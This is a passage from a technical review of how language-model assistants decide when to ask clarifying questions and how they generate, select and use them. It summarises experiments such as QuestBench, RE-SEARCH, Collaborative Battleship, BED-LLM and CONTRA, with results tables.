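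Sengupta's experiments show how much unexpected answers can reduce accuracy over several questions. The system learned how likely each answer was by asking a language model every question six times for each thing on the list. When the same model answered during the game, the system identified 48% to 50% of the things with seven questions. When the other model answered the same questions, the system identified only 18% to 19%.

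When all six of the first model's answers agreed, the second model contradicted them in only 6.6% to 9.0% of cases. If contradictions occur independently, 38% to 48% of seven-question games would still include at least one, which can be enough to make the system rule out the correct candidate. Sengupta recovered most of the loss by having the system allow for either model's answers and work out which model was answering.

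A policy can also keep its advantage when users give less helpful answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with a simulated user who gave a dismissive reply, such as "Just go with your best guess", 20% of the time. REVOIR's answer model did not allow for such replies, but with both Llama models tested, REVOIR still gave the best answers when users could not correct it. As the rate of dismissive replies rose to as high as 90%, the ReAct methods' answers got noticeably worse, while those from REVOIR and its EIG version held up.

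This was a fairly mild test, because a dismissive reply is easy to recognise and should leave the system's belief roughly unchanged, whereas a wrong reply looks like any other and moves the belief in the wrong direction.

### Failures that occur together

A question bank separates deciding when to ask from generating the question, though both may depend on the same knowledge. For example, an assistant that has not learned that there is a Rochester in Minnesota has no reason to ask which Rochester the user means, and could not write the question.

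REVOIR, for example, uses one language model to list the possible intents, write questions from that list and simulate the answers. If the list leaves out Minnesota, the questions are unlikely to mention it and none of the simulated answers will select it. The estimated VoI may therefore be low even though the assistant is about to book the wrong city. A question bank containing "New York or Minnesota?" might supply the missing intent, which would make the model look better at detecting ambiguity than it is on its own.

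Because of this connection, separate tests of the two abilities do not show how a complete system would perform. Suppose an assistant notices 70 of 100 ambiguous requests and, in a separate test, writes a useful question for 70 of the same 100. The complete system could ask useful questions for 70 requests if both successes fall on the same requests, about 49 if they are independent, and only 40 if they overlap as little as possible.

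*ClarEval* describes two failures in which a coding assistant never asks a question. In one, it ignores the ambiguity, for example by taking "clean up" to mean deleting rows with missing values. This was the most common failure when the assistant had only one turn. In the other, it invents a condition, such as "I will assume the data is sorted," although OpenAI's guidance would sometimes accept a stated assumption. Neither failure shows whether the assistant could have written a good question if someone had pointed out the ambiguity.

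Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, removed one or more facts from problems in mathematics, logic, biology and medicine. They then tested separately whether language models could estimate how many facts they needed and pick out which ones. In logic problems with two missing facts, the models underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. They also had trouble picking the right facts, and telling them the correct number helped only slightly.

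The models were therefore weak at judging both how much to ask and what to ask. These results are averages, however, so the two failures could occur on different problems. They are linked only if they tend to occur on the same ones.

By contrast, the models that Su and Cardie tested often recognised an ambiguity without asking about it. In those cases a model needs a better policy for deciding when to ask, and a question bank is a reasonable way to test that policy.

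### When is a fixed set of questions good enough?

Dong and colleagues argue that their control isolates the decision rule, and for a narrow research question the argument is good. If a policy has a question available that would easily settle what the user means and does not ask it, the failure is not due to the question.

Huang and colleagues used a similar control in four of their five subject areas, where the models chose from a complete list of facts and always received the correct value. The models still often stopped before they had enough information. On the logic problems, they could find the right answer when given all the missing facts, so the weakness was in how they gathered information. Huang and colleagues point out that with freely worded questions and simulated users, a failure might also come from a reply that is unhelpful or does not correspond to any of the missing facts.

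A fixed set of questions is also the right test for a system that will use one in practice, such as the psychiatric interviewer restricted to approved questions.

The argument is weaker when researchers use the results to predict which policy will do best with other questions. A Rochester assistant that never asks scores 0.6 whatever questions are available. It scores 0.3 less than the threshold policy when the question is fully revealing, which is a real fault, but 0.1 more when the answer is right only 60% of the time.

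If its beliefs and answer model are accurate, a VoI policy should handle a change of questions better than a confidence threshold, because it can decline to ask a poor question and the threshold can't. But an answer model that is accurate for clear, edited questions may be wrong about confusing ones.

Researchers can partly check for this by rerunning the same policies without the best questions, much as Rao and Daumé removed the original question from each set of ten.

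## Is it harder to choose a good question or to produce one?

A system can ask a poor question because its candidate set contains nothing better, or because it overlooks a better question in the set. Suppose the best question for the Rochester assistant is "New York or Minnesota?", which has a VoI of 0.4, but the assistant's generator doesn't produce it. The best question in the candidate set is "Is it the Rochester with the big hospital?" This confuses some users, so the answer points to the right city only 80% of the time and the VoI is 0.2. The assistant overlooks this question too and asks about breakfast, which has a VoI of zero. Its loss has two parts:

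VoI(best possible) − VoI(asked) = [VoI(best possible) − VoI(best in set)] + [VoI(best in set) − VoI(asked)]

Generation accounts for the first bracket and selection for the second, and each is 0.2 here. VoI also assumes that the system takes the best action after getting the answer. A language model may misinterpret or ignore the answer, so it can book in the wrong city even after asking a good question.

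### Choosing from a list that contains the right question

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether language models can choose a good question without having to write one. It deletes one fact needed to solve a reasoning problem and has the model pick which fact to ask about from a list. The list always includes the right choice, so every wrong choice is a failure of selection.

In the logic task, the model receives rules about an imaginary person, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and a few facts about her. It has to find the one further fact that would settle whether, say, Alice is pleasant. In the planning task, it has to find the shortest way to rearrange stacked blocks but isn't told exactly how they are arranged at the start. Some planning problems already contain enough information, so the right choice is "No questions needed". The other two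 tasks use school maths problems, written as equations or in words.

The table shows how often each model chose correctly when it received no worked examples and no instruction to reason step by step.

| | Logic | Planning | Maths, equations | Maths, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 96.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 94.7% | 91.3% |
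| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 96.7% | 86.8% |
| Simple search program, up to ten steps deep | 99.8% | 93.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Average number of options | 37.9 | 46.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Li and colleagues suspect the models did so well on the maths problems because these had far fewer options and needed shorter chains of reasoning. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reason step by step raised its planning score to 34.0%, but no model reached 50% on logic or planning with any prompt.

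Li and colleagues also tested whether the models failed because they couldn't do the reasoning. They restored the missing fact and kept only the problems for which a model solved at least one completed version. GPT-4o passed this check on all 1,150 logic problems but had picked the right question for only 27.4% of them. The check is lenient because a model can guess a true-or-false answer, but Huang and colleagues' models also solved the completed logic problems. On planning, keeping only the problems that passed the check raised GPT-4o's score from 24.5% to 33.4%, so weak reasoning explains part of the failure there.

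Models that were better at noticing that information was missing were only slightly better at identifying what was missing. The rank correlation between the two abilities, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings, was 0.09 for logic, 0.11 for planning and 0.26 to 0.29 for maths.

Huang and colleagues extended the logic and maths tasks to several missing facts and tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The maths had become so easy that the researchers had to write a harder version. On logic, however, no model picked exactly the right set of facts in more than 40% of problems with two facts missing, or in more than 20% with three. The measure is strict, since one wrong fact makes the whole set wrong.

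A bad first choice did less harm when the models could ask one question at a time. Huang and colleagues compared conversations in which the first question was about a needed fact with those in which only the second was. For 12 of 14 models, the share of conversations in which the model eventually got enough information differed by no more than five percentage points between the two groups. The comparison leaves out conversations in which both questions missed, so it shows that models can recover from one bad choice but doesn't show whether they can recover from several.

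### Choosing from other models' questions

*RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separated generating questions from selecting them by letting models choose from one another's questions. In its version of Twenty Questions, a model reads a description of the problem that a machine learning paper addresses, then tries to work out the paper's core idea by asking up to 100 yes/no questions. A second model, which has the full paper, answers "yes", "no" or "unknown". The 200 papers came from ICML 2026, and all appeared after the players' reported training cutoffs.

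After every ten questions, the player wrote down its best guess at the idea. Three language models scored each guess from 1 to 10 for how much of the idea it recovered. When people compared pairs of guesses, their majority verdict matched the models' verdict 91.2% of the time.

To test how well models choose questions, Gao and colleagues had four models each propose one question per turn and let one of the four pick which to ask. The table shows the scores after 30 questions. The scores for playing alone, except GPT-OSS-120B's, are calculated from the reported gains or losses.

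| Model that chooses | Playing alone | Choosing from the shared pool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.16 | 5.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.17 | 5.24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4.25 | 5.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.78 | 5.19 |

The three weaker models each gained more than a point, and it made no significant difference which model chose the question. The weaker models did not simply pick the strongest model's questions. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, chose GPT-5.4's question in 34% of turns and its own in 30%.

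Gao and colleagues also varied the proposals and the method of choosing separately for GPT-OSS-120B:

| Source of the questions | No deliberate choice | GPT-OSS-120B chooses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B alone | 4.16 (one proposal) | 4.57 (from four proposals) |
| Four models | 4.43 (random pick) | 5.20 |

Gao and colleagues concluded that question generation is the bottleneck, because replacing the model that chooses the question barely changes the score, while replacing a weak model's proposals with a mixed pool raises it considerably. A weak model can therefore recognise a good question but often can't produce one.

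This explains well why the models differ, but choosing also matters. In the second table, choosing adds 0.41 points with GPT-OSS-120B's own questions and 0.77 with the shared pool. Using other models' questions adds 0.27 points without a deliberate choice and 0.63 with one. Choosing therefore contributes slightly more than better proposals do. Weak models choose about as well as strong ones, so choosing doesn't explain the gap between them.

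GPT-5.4's loss of 0.59 points also shows that selection was far from perfect. Its own question was always in the pool, so always picking it would have given the model about 5.78, its score when playing alone. It did worse because it sometimes picked another model's question. Adding outside questions to a strong model's own can therefore lower its score unless the system also has a better way of choosing.

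### What the weaker models failed to produce

GPT-OSS-120B could produce the core ideas of some papers when asked for a long list of solutions, but it did not make good use of them in the game. Gao and colleagues found this when they tested whether the weaker models did worse because they had never come across the ideas they were looking for. Before playing, GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B each listed 30 possible solutions for 100 of the papers. On the 24 papers where both lists included the core idea, GPT-5.4 still finished 2.28 points ahead, compared with 2.54 across all 100.

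In another experiment, the models were given an overview of 20 to 42 possible approaches to read when writing their questions. One version of the overview included the paper's core idea without marking it, and another replaced that idea with a related technique that the paper didn't use. Including the core idea raised the final score by 1.25 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 1.08 for GPT-OSS-120B, but by only 0.16 for GPT-5.4.

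The models asked about the right idea in 67% to 89% of games, but about the substitute in only 29% to 52%. They typically asked about the right idea within the first six questions, so they did not find it by working through the list. They were good at recognising that it was worth a question when they were shown it.

On their own, the weaker models made two opposite mistakes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 started only about five lines of inquiry in 100 questions and kept asking about variants of the same idea. In one game, DeepSeek-V4-Flash learned that a method used statistics about a network's weights, then used dozens of questions to guess which statistic. GPT-OSS-120B started nearly 14 lines and often dropped one just after a "yes". Games with about eight lines tended to score best, even after the researchers adjusted for the model and the paper. Proposals from the same model probably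 share its habits, which may explain why four proposals from GPT-OSS-120B helped less than one from each of four models.

The models in this game don't decide whether to ask or act. Questions carry no penalty, and the models keep asking until they reach the limit. Their scores still suggest that such a decision would matter. The first ten questions raised scores by 1.3 to 3.2 points, but the next 20 raised them by only 0.2 to 0.8. A penalty of 0.05 points per question would have outweighed every model's gain from those 20 questions. With a much smaller penalty, GPT-5.4 should have continued well past question 30, because its score kept rising, while three of the other models should have stopped at question 30. The right time to stop therefore depends on which model writes the questions.

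### Making use of the answers

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, studied a game that does include the decision of whether to ask or act. In Collaborative Battleship, a player called the captain looks for ships hidden on a grid of 64 squares. On each turn, the captain either fires at a square or asks a yes/no question to a partner who can see the whole board. The captain has up to 40 shots and 15 questions.

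The researchers built three modules that each replace one of a language model's judgements with a calculation. The calculations use a sample of possible ship arrangements, weighted by how well each fits the shots and answers so far.

- The question module has the language model write up to ten questions, turns each into a short computer program, and runs the programs on the sampled arrangements to find the question with the highest EIG.
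- The move module fires at the square most likely to contain a ship.
- The decision module compares the chance of a hit now with the expected chance after the answer to the chosen question. It asks if the later chance, multiplied by 0.95, is still higher.

For example, if the best square has a 50% chance of containing a ship, the decision module asks only if the answer is expected to raise the best chance above 52.6%. This is one-step lookahead, with the 5% discount used instead of a penalty for asking.

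Each model played 54 games with each strategy, three on each of 18 boards, and GPT-5 answered all the questions. The F1 scores below combine the share of shots that hit a ship with the share of ship squares found. A perfect game scores 1.

| Strategy | Llama-4-Scout | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.367 | 0.450 | 0.716 |
| With question module | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.698 |
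| With move module | 0.685 | 0.727 | 0.708 |
| With question and move modules | 0.741 | 0.753 | 0.722 |
| With all three modules | 0.764 | 0.782 | Not tested |

Better questions alone added only 0.026 for Llama-4-Scout and 0.021 for GPT-4o, while the move module alone added 0.318 and 0.277. The questions did improve a lot, with Llama-4-Scout's average EIG rising from 0.242 to 0.469 bits, close to the maximum of 0.531 for a yes/no question when each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong.

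The weaker models evidently collected information they could not turn into good shots. A program that asked no questions and always fired at the most likely square scored 0.614, far more than Llama-4-Scout scored with nearly 15 questions per game. It also matched the 42 human players, who averaged 0.615 and asked about eight questions. Once the move module interpreted the answers, better questions helped Llama-4-Scout more than before, adding 0.056 to its score, but they still added only 0.026 to GPT-4o's.

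The decision module added 0.023 for Llama-4-Scout and 0.029 for GPT-4o. With 54 games per strategy, differences this small may partly be chance. The game also gives the module little opportunity to help, because there is no penalty for asking until the captain runs out of questions. With the module, both models used almost all of their 15 questions, and GPT-4o's average rose from 11.6 to 15.0 per game. The module mainly changed the timing. Llama-4-Scout on its own tended to use up its questions at the start, whereas the module saved some for later. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much a good ask-or-act decision helps when every question burdens a user.

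GPT-5 barely benefited from the question and move modules. Without them, it already asked about eight questions per game, with an average expected information gain (EIG) of 0.470 bits, and used the answers well.

The question module has the model write several questions and then picks one, so it combines generation and selection. Its success still shows that Llama-4-Scout could write nearly ideal questions, but the model didn't reliably produce one on its first attempt. Without the module, 18.5% of its questions could not provide any new information. With ten attempts and a calculation to choose among them, that share fell to 0.2%. GPT-OSS-120B gained much less from choosing among its own proposals in the research game, though it had only four proposals and no exact calculation to rank them.

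Grand and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version of *Guess Who?*, in which the player must identify one of 100 characters from a list of their traits. The player always asked eight questions and then made one guess, so again it never had to decide whether to ask or act. Each strategy played 60 games.

| Strategy | Llama-4-Scout | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 30.0% | 61.7% |
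| Better questions | 45.0% | 72.9% |
| Better use of the answers | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| Both | 72.4% | 90.0% |

Better questions helped far more than they had in Battleship. For GPT-4o, they helped more than better use of the answers did. Together, the two improvements added 28.3 percentage points for GPT-4o, more than the sum of their separate effects, which was 16.2 points.

### Which step limits a system?

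The experiments differ on which step is weaker partly because useful questions are harder to think of in some tasks than in others. In Battleship, any question that splits the possible arrangements about evenly will do, such as "Does row F contain any part of a ship?", and there are so many of these that ten attempts will usually include one. In the research game, the possible ideas are unlimited, and a model can't ask about an approach it hasn't thought of. In QuestBench's logic task, the model chooses from a list of about 38 facts, so it doesn't have to think of a question, but finding the right one means following a chain of rules.

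Even in an open-ended task, generation is not always the weak step. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes a system that writes critical questions about arguments. One language model wrote eight questions per argument, and the system kept three. When an oracle chose from the same questions, the share of useful selections rose by 34.2 percentage points. Many candidate sets therefore contained useful questions that the other selection methods had missed.

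Listing the possible intents can make a task much easier. Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, tested this with a game in which a model has up to 30 turns to identify one of the world's 40 largest cities. In one version, the model could see which cities were still possible. In the other, it saw only its earlier questions and the answers. Each model played each version 120 times.

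| Model | Reasons before asking | Success with the list | Success without the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 100% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 77% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 100% | 94% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | No | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | Yes | 100% | 93% |

Without the list, the Qwen models almost always failed unless they reasoned first. Reasoning apparently let them work out most of what the list would have told them. The complete list of diseases in *Uncertainty of Thoughts* had a similar effect. A system can also write such a list itself and use it to guide its questions. *BED-LLM* (2025) found this effective when the possibilities were distinct, but less so when they overlapped in complex ways.

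The city list helped the questioning model interpret answers as well as think of questions, because a separate model removed the cities that each answer ruled out. This may explain why Qwen3-8B without reasoning succeeded in only 8% of games when it had no list, even though its questions gathered an average of 4.95 of the 5.32 bits needed to identify one of 40 cities. That is enough information to narrow the 40 cities to one or two.

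Some of this failure probably came from poor use of the answers. But Pedrozo and colleagues measured information against their own list of 40 cities, and a model that couldn't see the list may still have been considering many others when only one or two of the 40 remained. Huang and colleagues better isolated the use of answers by giving different models the same finished game of Twenty Questions, and found that stronger models named the target more often.

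The weak step in a clarifying assistant probably varies with the request in the same way. When a user asks for a flight to London, there are few possible destinations, so the question is easy to write and the harder problem is deciding whether to ask it. When a user wants help with a Valentine's Day card, no list covers everything that might matter about the couple, and the quality of the card depends much more on which questions the assistant can think of. If the user then describes a shared joke and the assistant still writes a generic card, it has failed to use the answer, and better questions won't fix that.

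Developers can look for the weak step by adding a known good question to the system's candidate set. If the system doesn't ask it, the selection policy is at fault. If the system asks it but still acts wrongly, it has failed to use the answer. If it asks and then acts correctly, the original candidate set was the problem. Either the system was unable to write the question, or its list of possible intents lacked the meaning that the question revealed. Developers can check which by adding that meaning to the list and letting the system write the question itself.

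## What must a system add to write its own questions?

A system that writes its own questions must do during the conversation what people do in advance when they write a question bank, from working out what users might mean to discarding questions that make no sense. The table lists the steps in order, with an example of how the Rochester hotel assistant could fail at each.

| Step | Example of failure |
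|---|---|
| Propose possible intents | The list contains only Rochester, New York, so there seems to be nothing to ask. |
| Propose varied questions that cover them | Every candidate is about price. |
| Remove duplicates | Five of the ten candidates are versions of "New York or Minnesota?" |
| Predict free-text answers | The user types "the one near Buffalo", which matches no predicted answer. |
| Estimate each question's value | The breakfast question ranks above the city question. |
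| Check that the user can answer it and that it assumes nothing false | The assistant asks about the Mayo Clinic in New York. |
| Stop when no candidate is good enough | The assistant asks about breakfast because nothing better is available. |
| Revise the intents after an unexpected answer | The user says "Kent" and the assistant books New York. |

### An early design: generate, then select

*Open-domain clarification question generation without question examples* (White, Poesia and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system that writes its own candidate questions and then selects one. The system plays a guessing game in which it and a partner see the same ten photographs. The partner has one in mind, and the system asks yes/no questions to find out which.

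The researchers had no example questions to train on, so they started with an image captioner, which writes a caption for each picture. Fixed rules then turn every noun phrase in the caption into a question, such as "Are there surfboards?" Each caption yields about ten candidate questions.

The researchers generated training examples for the answer model automatically. A question taken from a picture's own caption counted as a "yes" for that picture, and a question from another picture's caption counted as a "no". Some of the "no" labels were wrong, since two pictures can both contain surfboards, but the model predicted 94% of a hand-labelled test set correctly. The system asks the question with the highest expected information gain (EIG), updates its belief by Bayes' rule and repeats. In games with people, it stopped when the entropy of its belief fell below 1.0 or after 20 questions.

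With human partners, the system found the right picture in 75.5% of games after an average of 6.4 questions, compared with 10% for a blind guess. In a second test, which was closer to clarification, the partner began by describing the target, one of 25 pictures. The system was right 58.5% of the time from the description alone and 75.0% after asking questions.

The candidate pictures limited how well the system could do. In simulated games with everyday photographs, its first question provided about 0.52 bits of information, while a question that split the pictures evenly would provide 1 bit. This rose to 0.72 bits when the researchers picked pictures from two equal groups, such as motorcycles and baseballs, which made a good dividing question easy to express.

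White and colleagues avoided two of the hardest steps by using the pictures as a complete list of intents and limiting replies to "yes", "no" or "N/A".

### Proposing what the user might mean

Without a list of intents, a system can use a language model to suggest what the user might mean, but the suggestions are often poor. *BED-LLM* shows two problems, using a guessing game about famous people. When the researchers sampled 200 separate guesses from a model after two answers, most named the same few people, such as Vincent van Gogh. The guesses can also contradict what the user has said. When told that the person was male and associated with civil rights, GPT-4o-mini listed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks among its guesses.

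BED-LLM therefore rebuilds its list at every turn:

1. The language model writes a batch of candidates together, under a prompt that calls for variety. In the guessing games, the target is at least 15.
2. The system removes duplicates.
3. For each candidate, the model estimates how likely the user would have been to give each of the earlier answers. The system drops the candidate if any of these probabilities is below 20%.
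4. Candidates from the previous turn stay on the list if they fit the latest answer. If the list is too short, the model writes more.
5. The system treats all the survivors as equally likely.

The model then writes 15 questions that should divide the list into roughly equal parts, and the system asks the one with the highest EIG.

The researchers tested this on Twenty Questions with 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. The questioner knew only the category. Across six language models, BED-LLM identified the target 37.4 percentage points more often than the same model did when it simply asked questions. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, including versions with one part changed.

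| Version | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o simply asks questions | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Full method | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| No check against earlier answers | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| GPT-4o picks the question instead of the EIG calculation | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Picks the question that splits the list most evenly | 83% | 63% | 40% |

Removing the check against earlier answers hurt performance most on animals and things, where the system did worse than GPT-4o with no added method. Carefully calculating which question to ask helps little if earlier answers have already ruled out half the listed intents.

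BED-LLM's advantage may depend on the model and the implementation. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt BED-LLM with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B. This version did worse on the animals task than the same model asking questions directly.

A list of possible meanings can also be varied and consistent but leave out the right one. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) had two language models propose up to four readings of each of 155 database questions. The reference readings gave 208 distinct results, of which one model's proposals missed 67 and the other's missed 62, or about 30% each. Some misses were only differences in format, such as column order, but no later step can recover a meaning that is missing from the list.

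Treating the intents as equally likely is a poor basis for deciding whether to ask, though it is reasonable in a guessing game. If the travel assistant gave London, England and London, Ontario a probability of 50% each, a question that established which one the user meant would seem to have a VoI of 0.5. With the true probabilities of 97% and 3%, its VoI is 0.03. Duplicate entries cause a similar error. If "Rochester, New York", "Rochester, NY" and "Rochester, Minnesota" are separate entries, Rochester, New York gets two-thirds of the probability just because it is listed twice.

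### Proposing varied questions and removing duplicates

A language model that writes several questions about the same request tends to repeat itself. BED-LLM deals with this by showing the model the list of intents that its questions should divide. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) instead has the model label what each question is about, which doesn't require a list.

For the request "Give me some gift ideas", for example, the model might write a question about how much the user wants to spend and label it "budget". The next prompt includes that question and its label and rules out reusing the label, so the model has to ask about something else, such as who the gift is for. The model makes up the labels as it goes, so the designers don't have to predict what requests might leave out. CLAIM generates three questions this way. Yang and colleagues did not test a version without labels, so it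 is unclear how much the labels help.

A system can also keep generating questions until it finds no new ones. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for programming tasks, where a request often leaves out details such as how to handle an empty input. In each round, a language model writes questions twice, once after seeing the questions found so far, which encourages it to fill gaps, and once after seeing only the request, so that the existing questions don't steer it. The model then reviews all the questions together and merges those that overlap. The process ends after two rounds in a row with no new questions, or at a fixed limit.

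With four language models, about four rounds were enough to find most of the questions marked as necessary in the test. Each round also added many unnecessary ones, so CONTRA relies on later steps to remove them.

*Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that records what is missing before it writes any questions. The assistant turns business problems, such as finding the best route for a courier, into mathematical ones. If the user hasn't said whether the courier must return to the start, the assistant adds this to a list of open gaps. At each turn it can add up to three gaps, and then it writes three candidate questions, each tied to a gap it has not yet asked about.

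The assistant was tested on 100 incomplete problems, and a conversation counted as successful if its questions covered every important missing requirement. When the assistant offered a choice of answers with each question, the full method succeeded 67.5% of the time, compared with 50.6% for the same language model without it, but the user had to answer about four times as many questions (10.0 instead of 2.4). With free-form questions, the method raised the success rate from 47.2% to 53.8%, while a version without the list of gaps reached only 46.0%. Keeping track of gaps therefore helps a system cover them.

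Removing duplicates carries its own risk, because two candidates that look the same can differ in a way that matters later. In an example from AskWise, a user asks for total revenue. The completed orders add up to $100, and one pending order has no amount on record. The total is $100 whether or not pending orders count, so a system that merges readings with the same result would merge these two. If someone then enters $50 for the pending order, the total becomes $150 with pending orders and stays $100 without them.

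Liang and colleagues checked how common this is by comparing pairs of competing readings before and after swapping two values in the database. In 424 of 1,206 cases, the readings agreed before the swap and disagreed after it. They also removed duplicates from two language models' proposals by comparing the proposals' results. When they compared results on both versions of the database instead of one, the share of reference results that remained rose by 8.7 percentage points for one model and 10.0 for the other.

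### Predicting what the user will say

The simplest answer model assumes that each intent leads to one definite answer, as in Hu and colleagues' *Uncertainty of Thoughts* and the method that Kobalczyk and colleagues tested. The best question is then the one that splits the list of intents most evenly.

BED-LLM predicts a probability for each answer instead. It uses a second form of the EIG formula, which gives the same result as the first when both use the same probabilities:

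EIG(q) = H(answer) − Σ b(θ) H(answer, given intent θ)

The first term is the uncertainty about what the user will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the system knew the intent. The researchers illustrate the difference with a game about a famous man born in the 20th century. "Is this person European?" has an answer uncertainty of 0.97 bits, which falls to 0.17 once the system knows who the person is, so its EIG is 0.80 bits. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" starts at 0.89 bits and falls only to 0.88, because knowing the name rarely reveals the answer. Its EIG is 0.01 bits, but a system that used only the first term would rate the two questions almost equally.

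With GPT-4o, the version that chose even splits trailed the full method by 10 percentage points on animals and by more than 20 on celebrities and things. Part of that gap comes from ignoring uncertain answers.

The formula requires a list of possible answers, which yes/no questions supply. For film recommendations, BED-LLM instead had the model write five options for each question, the last of which was always "none of the above". A simulated user rated the resulting recommendations somewhat more highly than those from a model that simply asked questions.

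Users often type a reply that isn't among the predicted answers. In *BALAR* (2026), a language model weights each predicted answer by how well the reply matches it. Suppose the Rochester assistant predicted "New York" and "Minnesota", and the user types "the one near Buffalo, I think". If the model gives New York a weight of 0.9 and Minnesota 0.1, the probability the assistant assigns to New York rises from 60% to about 93%, rather than to 100%.

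The other option is to predict the text of the user's reply. In REVOIR, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model play a user with each possible intent and write a one-sentence reply to every candidate question. This allows any wording, but the model predicts only one reply to each question per intent, and real users with the same intent will not all give the same reply.

### Estimating whether the answer matters

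CLAIM values a question by how much it brings the answers of different language models into agreement. First, five models respond to the original request, and the system groups the responses by meaning, much as INTENT-SIM does with simulated replies. High entropy across the groups suggests that the request is unclear. Another model separately judges whether the request is missing something important. When the two signals disagree, as they did for 52% of the training requests, a further model decides between them.

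If the system decides to ask, it tests each of its three candidate questions. A language model writes a plausible reply to the question, the five models respond again with that reply in view, and the system measures how much the entropy of their responses drops. It picks the question with the largest drop. This measure is closer to VoI than EIG about intents is, because it covers the final responses and not just the user's intent. A question that doesn't change the responses scores about zero, even if it reveals a lot about the user.

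Yang and colleagues used this process to produce about 10,000 training examples for a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B. For comparison, they trained another copy on questions from the same process, chosen without measuring the fall in entropy. A separate model judged whether each trained model's questions were about the right missing detail.

| Test set | Without the entropy measure | With it |
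|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test | 43.1% | 55.2% |
| IN3 | 50.5% | 71.6% |
| CLAMBER | 45.0% | 62.3% |

Choosing well among just three candidates therefore made a large difference. The estimates are rough, however. Five responses can form only seven combinations of group sizes, from all alike to all different, so the entropy has only seven possible values. Each question also gets only one simulated reply, so the score is the gain from one possible answer, not the average over several.

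In programming, a system can run code to find out whether the answer to a question matters. For each question, CONTRA writes two plausible answers that differ only on the point in question. A language model then writes three programs for each answer, and the system runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts as stable if at least two of the three programs for that answer produce it, which prevents a bug in a single program from looking like a real difference in behaviour. CONTRA keeps the question only if the two answers lead to different stable outputs on at least one input.

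Fang and colleagues compared CONTRA with three other methods on 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones, with up to five questions per task. Precision is the share of a system's questions that matched a necessary question not yet covered. Recall is the share of necessary questions the system asked. The figures are averages over four language models.

| Method | How it decides what to ask | Precision | Recall | F1 |
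|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | The model chooses to ask or write code | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| Ask-or-Assume | A second model reviews that choice | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | Asks when sample programs for the request disagree | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | Tests each question's answers separately | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

ClarifyGPT also runs programs, but it compares programs written for the same unclear request. These programs can differ because of bugs, which leads ClarifyGPT to ask about things that were already clear. CONTRA links each difference to a particular question.

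With GPT-5-mini, the behaviour test raised precision from 28.0% to 36.2% but lowered recall from 38.9% to 34.6%, so it discarded some necessary questions. A small sample of inputs can easily miss a difference that appears only in rare cases.

Better questions improved the finished programs only slightly. With GPT-5.5, 64.6% of the programs passed their tests, compared with 62.5% for direct prompting and 64.0% for ClarifyGPT. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57.3% passed, compared with 56.1% for direct prompting. The models may often have guessed the missing details correctly, so the questions added little even though they matched the list of necessary ones.

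AskWise applies a similar test to databases. It asks about a choice only after finding two possible queries or data corrections that differ in that choice alone and give different results. In the revenue example, it would have to find that the missing amount could change the total before asking whether pending orders count.

These tests are meant to remove questions whose VoI is zero, but a question can pass them and still not be worth asking. CONTRA treats a difference in the seventh decimal place the same as a difference in which records a program deletes, and it ignores how likely each answer is.

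### Checking the question itself

A question about something important is still a bad one to ask if the request already answers it. Before running any code, CONTRA checks whether the question concerns behaviour that the task requires and whether the request already answers it. For the second check, the model must quote the text that settles the matter. With GPT-5-mini, precision fell from 36.2% to 26.5% without the second check and to 31.3% without the first.

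It is harder to establish whether the user can answer a question. BED-LLM's formula helps when a question has no predictable answer for a given intent, as with the question about heavy metal. REVOIR's simulated user can reply "That is irrelevant" when a question doesn't apply, which lowers the question's estimated value. Both methods depend on the language model's estimate of what a user would know.

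None of these systems directly checks questions for false assumptions. The Mayo Clinic question, which puts the Minnesota clinic in New York, could pass most of the tests above. It concerns the booking, the request doesn't answer it, and different answers lead to different hotels. If the model that wrote the question has the clinic's location wrong, it will also predict confident answers, so the estimated value will be high. A designer could add a step that lists the facts a question takes for granted and looks them up in a reliable source. CONTRA's quotations show how such a step might work, but they cover only what the user wrote, not facts about the world.

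### Stopping when no candidate is good enough

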